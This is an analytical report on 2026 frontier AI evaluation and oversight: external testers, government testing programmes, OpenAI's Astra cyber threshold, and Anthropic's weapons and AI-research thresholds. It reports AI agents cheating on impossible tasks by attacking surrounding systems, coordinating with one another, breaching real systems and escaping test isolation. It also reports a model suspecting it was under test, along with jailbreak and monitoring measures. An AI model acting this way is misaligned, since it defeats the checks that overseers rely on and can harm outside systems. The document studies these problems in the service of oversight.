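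Written tests can suggest a much larger effect. In another study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of people could write one without the model, about 34% could with it. But the laboratory trial suggests that much of a beginner's difficulty lies in carrying out the protocol. A developer that relied on written tests alone would probably overestimate how much a model helped novices in 2025.

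The trial cannot answer the question for current models, because developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared, about six months after the experiment. A better model might give clearer instructions or recognise from a photograph that a culture has gone wrong, and beginners may also have become better at using AI. A new trial might still not find a large effect, because reading instructions does not give beginners manual skill. Finding out would require another trial, which would need many more participants to detect anything but a large change in the completion rate.

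### Who does the testing

Developers run most tests themselves, and the outsiders who test their models have very different powers.

| Tester | What it examines | Can it insist on access? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff | Models and safeguards before each stage of use | Yes |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Alignment and safeguards, during training and internal use | No, their agreements with OpenAI set the terms |
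| US government | Hacking ability before wider release | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects | No |
| European Commission | General-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk | Yes |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions get this extra scrutiny.

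Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. This work is useful, but none of the four is specifically assigned to test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

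Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the actual terms are much narrower, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out problems an outsider would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

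Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's agreement, under which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was missing, which they could not do if OpenAI tested its models alone. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

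In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary testing programme on June 2, 2026. Developers can submit a model for evaluation, and if officials designate it a "covered frontier model", the government gets access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The benchmarks for deciding which models qualify are classified. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

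The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train for them. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because outsiders cannot judge a test without knowing who ran it, for how long and with what elicitation.

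Some members of Congress want to make government tests compulsory. A bill introduced on November 10 would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through. Even 60 days would be too short for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

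The civilian testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of only $10 million and no permanent director. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregated news report, says that the centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has much more money. The Institute reported in 2025 that leading models outperformed experts on some laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. It depends on developers for access to models before release.

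Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The law gives it the strongest powers over models that a company offers in Europe, but an outsider would still need the skill and computing power to elicit a model's best performance. The group with 2,000 chips might keep its model to itself, and none of these arrangements guarantees that anyone outside the group would ever test it.

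### When the test itself does harm

Agents under test reached real systems several times in 2026, including in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that Anthropic also found its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when its models began to coordinate and cheat on tasks that had been made impossible by mistake. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had found a way to communicate again.

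OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. These measures did not prevent another escape on September 20, when a model in training got limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

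In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they include watching for unexpected activity, notifying the government, and confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. According to CSIS, OpenAI had not managed that last step before the July attack.

Stricter isolation makes tests safer but less realistic. Browser access was one of the two things that most improved gpt-oss's performance in biology, so a test without it could underestimate what an attacker could do with a model. Testers can partly compensate with saved copies of web pages and simulated networks. They should also allow for the effect of isolation when they compare the result with the threshold.

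## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed: three decisions from 2026

Test results alone rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026 OpenAI had to decide this for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had to decide it for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. The evidence was incomplete each time, and the two companies handled their doubts differently.

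### OpenAI's Astra and cyberattacks

On August 6, after several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

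Without waiting to find out whether Astra met either condition, OpenAI paused any internal uses of the model that fell short of stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including in training and tests.

Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it also found and used two flaws that were new to the testers.

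In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The user only had to open a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results are impressive but do not clearly satisfy the first condition. They concern browsers and one operating system, while the condition requires "many" critical systems and no human help. In an earlier post, OpenAI had described even the lower High level as including working remote attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Someone with only the published results could reasonably have argued that Astra was High. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence together, and it may have had evidence it did not publish.

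#### What acting on doubt cost and gained

OpenAI described the delays and extra computing on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold and did not restart until August 28. Many other Astra projects were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

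Doubt about Astra caused only part of this. OpenAI imposed the two-week pause after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it would have needed better isolation and monitoring even if Astra had turned out to be harmless. Nobody has published separate costs for the response to the attack and the response to the doubt about Astra.

The main benefit was having the controls in place for the 25 days before OpenAI was sure. Before the Hugging Face attack, the company had not monitored every training run and test in which a model used tools. If it had waited for a firm finding, it would have spent most of August training and testing a very capable hacking model under weaker controls. The July attack had started in such a test.

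An invented example shows why a fairly small doubt can justify acting. Suppose that early controls cost $50 million, and that running a Critical model without them carries a 5% chance of $10 billion in damage, which the controls would prevent. The expected damage from a Critical model is then $500 million. If p is the probability that the model really is Critical, the controls are worth their cost when:

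p × $500 million > $50 million, so p > 10%

A company that waited until a threshold had more likely than not been crossed would act much too late. This result depends entirely on the assumed damage, the number companies know least about.

#### A restricted release

OpenAI then began releasing Astra with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on account monitoring and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) to catch the forbidden requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

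OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems to cheat on a very hard task, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it isn't conclusive because OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it already knew about.

The safeguards can disrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they can wrongly flag such work as misuse, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the programming interface stops. A defender could lose hours of work this way.

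OpenAI promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. Its September 1 announcement contains no results from them.

### Anthropic and new biological or chemical weapons

Anthropic handled its doubts about weapons in the opposite way. In June it published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of the company's two thresholds for these weapons.

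Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that the model had reached CB-1 but fell short of CB-2 because it could not do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

#### How a model can help experts and still miss CB-2

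A model can save experts a lot of time without being able to replace them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams that included experts had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on two problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5, a September model that Anthropic had also placed below CB-2, was 8.4 days.

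In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, and in the other, 14 of 16 thought so. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and treated small variations on existing work as new. It was good at searching the literature and at calculations, but poor at judging which ideas and technical details mattered.

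If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate means the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast. Suppose a state laboratory with a leading specialist needs 12 months to develop a new weapon. Eight months go to reading and calculation, and four to decisions and experiments that depend on the specialist. With the model, the reading and calculation would take about one month, and the whole project about five. A team without the specialist would also get through the reading quickly, but it would still not know which approach to try. The model would fall below CB-2 because the second team would still have no weapon, even though the first had been helped significantly.

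This explains the June finding, but it also shows a gap in the thresholds. The laboratory in the example could now complete more than two projects a year instead of one, which raises the risk even though nobody has gained a new ability. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns people who would otherwise need a specialist. Neither directly covers a programme that already has a specialist and now works faster. Anthropic could answer that few such programmes exist and most could succeed without AI, so a model that creates new attackers is the greater concern. That priority is reasonable, but a large enough speed-up for existing programmes could still add more risk than new attackers would.

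Anthropic had reworded CB-2 only a month before the June finding. The old wording covered help to teams backed by experts, so under it Anthropic would have found it much harder to place Mythos 5 below the threshold while reporting that the model significantly helped well-resourced attackers.

#### Safeguards and outside views

Anthropic kept strong safeguards whether or not its models crossed CB-2. The public version of the November model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations must pass a verification programme to use the less restricted Mythos version for biology. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, though Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust.

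Anthropic also set out to build an automated system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic, which made the comparison itself, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met this goal in October, almost three months early.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls below CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has not specified what result would put a model above it. If the next model produces a report that scores 4 out of 10, outsiders will not know whether that is enough. He also doubts that the exercise would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' poor judgement. A test of this kind measures what a few teams managed in two days, and several of them had trouble with the software, which a determined programme would have months to solve.

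The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the November model before its release. According to Help Net Security, the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models did that it was being tested. That gives outsiders another reason to want a wide margin below CB-2.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers the company's rate of progress as well as its models. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which no current model seems close to doing. Or Anthropic could observe or expect a doubling of its pace of progress, relative to both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must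 seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

#### From February to September

Well before the threshold looked close, METR (2026) found in a May review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and not detailed enough. Anthropic had also neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably without fully automating it.

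In July, METR's Thomas Kwa looked at Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could accomplish. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, the pace of progress may not have doubled, because researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

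In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement but leaves almost no margin. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

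The September card for Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×, according to Mowshowitz.

#### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR staff investigated the question inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, and internal forecasts. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

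The capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that people were still doing the research, with AI as an assistant, and that METR did not think AI could yet make very significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

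The figures in circulation measure quite different things:

| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Capability growth since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9× |
| The same, with the benchmarks analysed in other ways | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
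| Kwa's estimate of each researcher's output, from coding agents alone | More than 2× |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12× |

The second and third rows come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), which notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less tidy work may be slower. The 12× figure is the weakest in the table. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. If staff were 12 times as productive and progress only doubled in pace, something else would have to be holding the research back, yet METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next year.

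#### Whether METR and the September card conflict

They conflict less than they appear to, partly because METR had newer data. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. Including those models rules out the argument that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

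The two findings also concern different questions. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index and now gain 19. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 9 points, it has added 7.2. That alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, which is less than a doubling. But the policy only requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and 80% surely qualifies.

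The choice of baseline can also change the answer. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already contributing 1 of the 10 points a year then, progress without AI was 9 points a year, and the current pace is 2.1 times as fast. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without AI was 12 points a year, the ratio is 1.6. The policy calls for both comparisons, so the same data could support either answer.

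Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the threshold "has already been crossed", judging from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. She has a good case under the policy's wording, because Anthropic does not have to observe a full doubling if it expects one, and METR had found a pace close to double and no clear obstacle to further acceleration. Her conclusion is harder to defend if the threshold requires the measured pace to have passed 2×, because the interval for that pace starts at 1.5×.

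#### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

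He also defended the redactions. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second risk is real, since the acceleration that worries METR would be worse if every company could copy it. But METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

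On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the card for Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner considers the two statements compatible, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

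Mowshowitz objects strongly to the finding about Mythos 5.2. METR's 1.9× estimate refers to a later internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in capability. He does not see how Anthropic could be confident that using one of them had not accelerated its research. The objection seems fair, because a threshold on a company's pace of research is hard to apply to one model at a time, and a company could keep finding that each new model made only a small difference.

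Relying on expectations lets a company act before the acceleration shows up in finished models. Anthropic had admitted in a November 2 filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the expectation. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much it expects them to speed up its research, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen.

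Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the threshold by recording all critical development work and using AI to search those records for threats from staff or from AI systems. It also plans more research on security and more thorough tests of its models' alignment. The policy recommends stricter measures for the industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

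### Burden of proof and independence

| | Astra and cyberattacks | Mythos and new weapons | Anthropic and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did while in doubt | Applied stricter controls | Treated CB-2 as not reached | Treated the threshold as not met until November |
| Main evidence | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks | Exercises with expert teams | Capability trends and forecasts |
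| Outside scrutiny | Promised, with no results in the announcement | Three organisations tested the November model | METR, for 11 weeks, with heavy redactions |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

OpenAI put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to treat Astra as safe. If it had instead required proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, it would have run Astra under weaker controls until September. If Anthropic had put the burden of proof where OpenAI did, it would have had to act on its AI research threshold by November 5 at the latest, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes a doubling. It might have had to act in July. Its uncertainty about CB-2 might also have been enough to treat that threshold as crossed.

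Acting on every doubt also has drawbacks. Nobody can completely rule out that a strong model is dangerous, so a company that took the rule literally would put all its best models at the top level. Biologists and network defenders would lose useful tools, and readers could no longer tell Astra from an ordinary model by its Critical label. A company could avoid this by stating in advance how much doubt it will accept, for example by committing to add the safeguards once it puts the probability of a crossing above 10%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a number.

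Some of these decisions deserve more trust because they went against the company's interests. OpenAI delayed and restricted its product by calling Astra Critical, although the label also advertised how powerful the model was. Anthropic's finding that its models fall below CB-2 is convenient for a company that sells them, so it needs stronger outside support. Anthropic's November filing is harder to judge. Admitting that it had met the threshold invited more scrutiny of its safety work, but a company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose its risks.

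METR had the best access of any outsider in the three cases, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic, the company it was examining. But it could not make Anthropic act on its findings. Amodei's November proposals would give regulators that power by letting them block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable.
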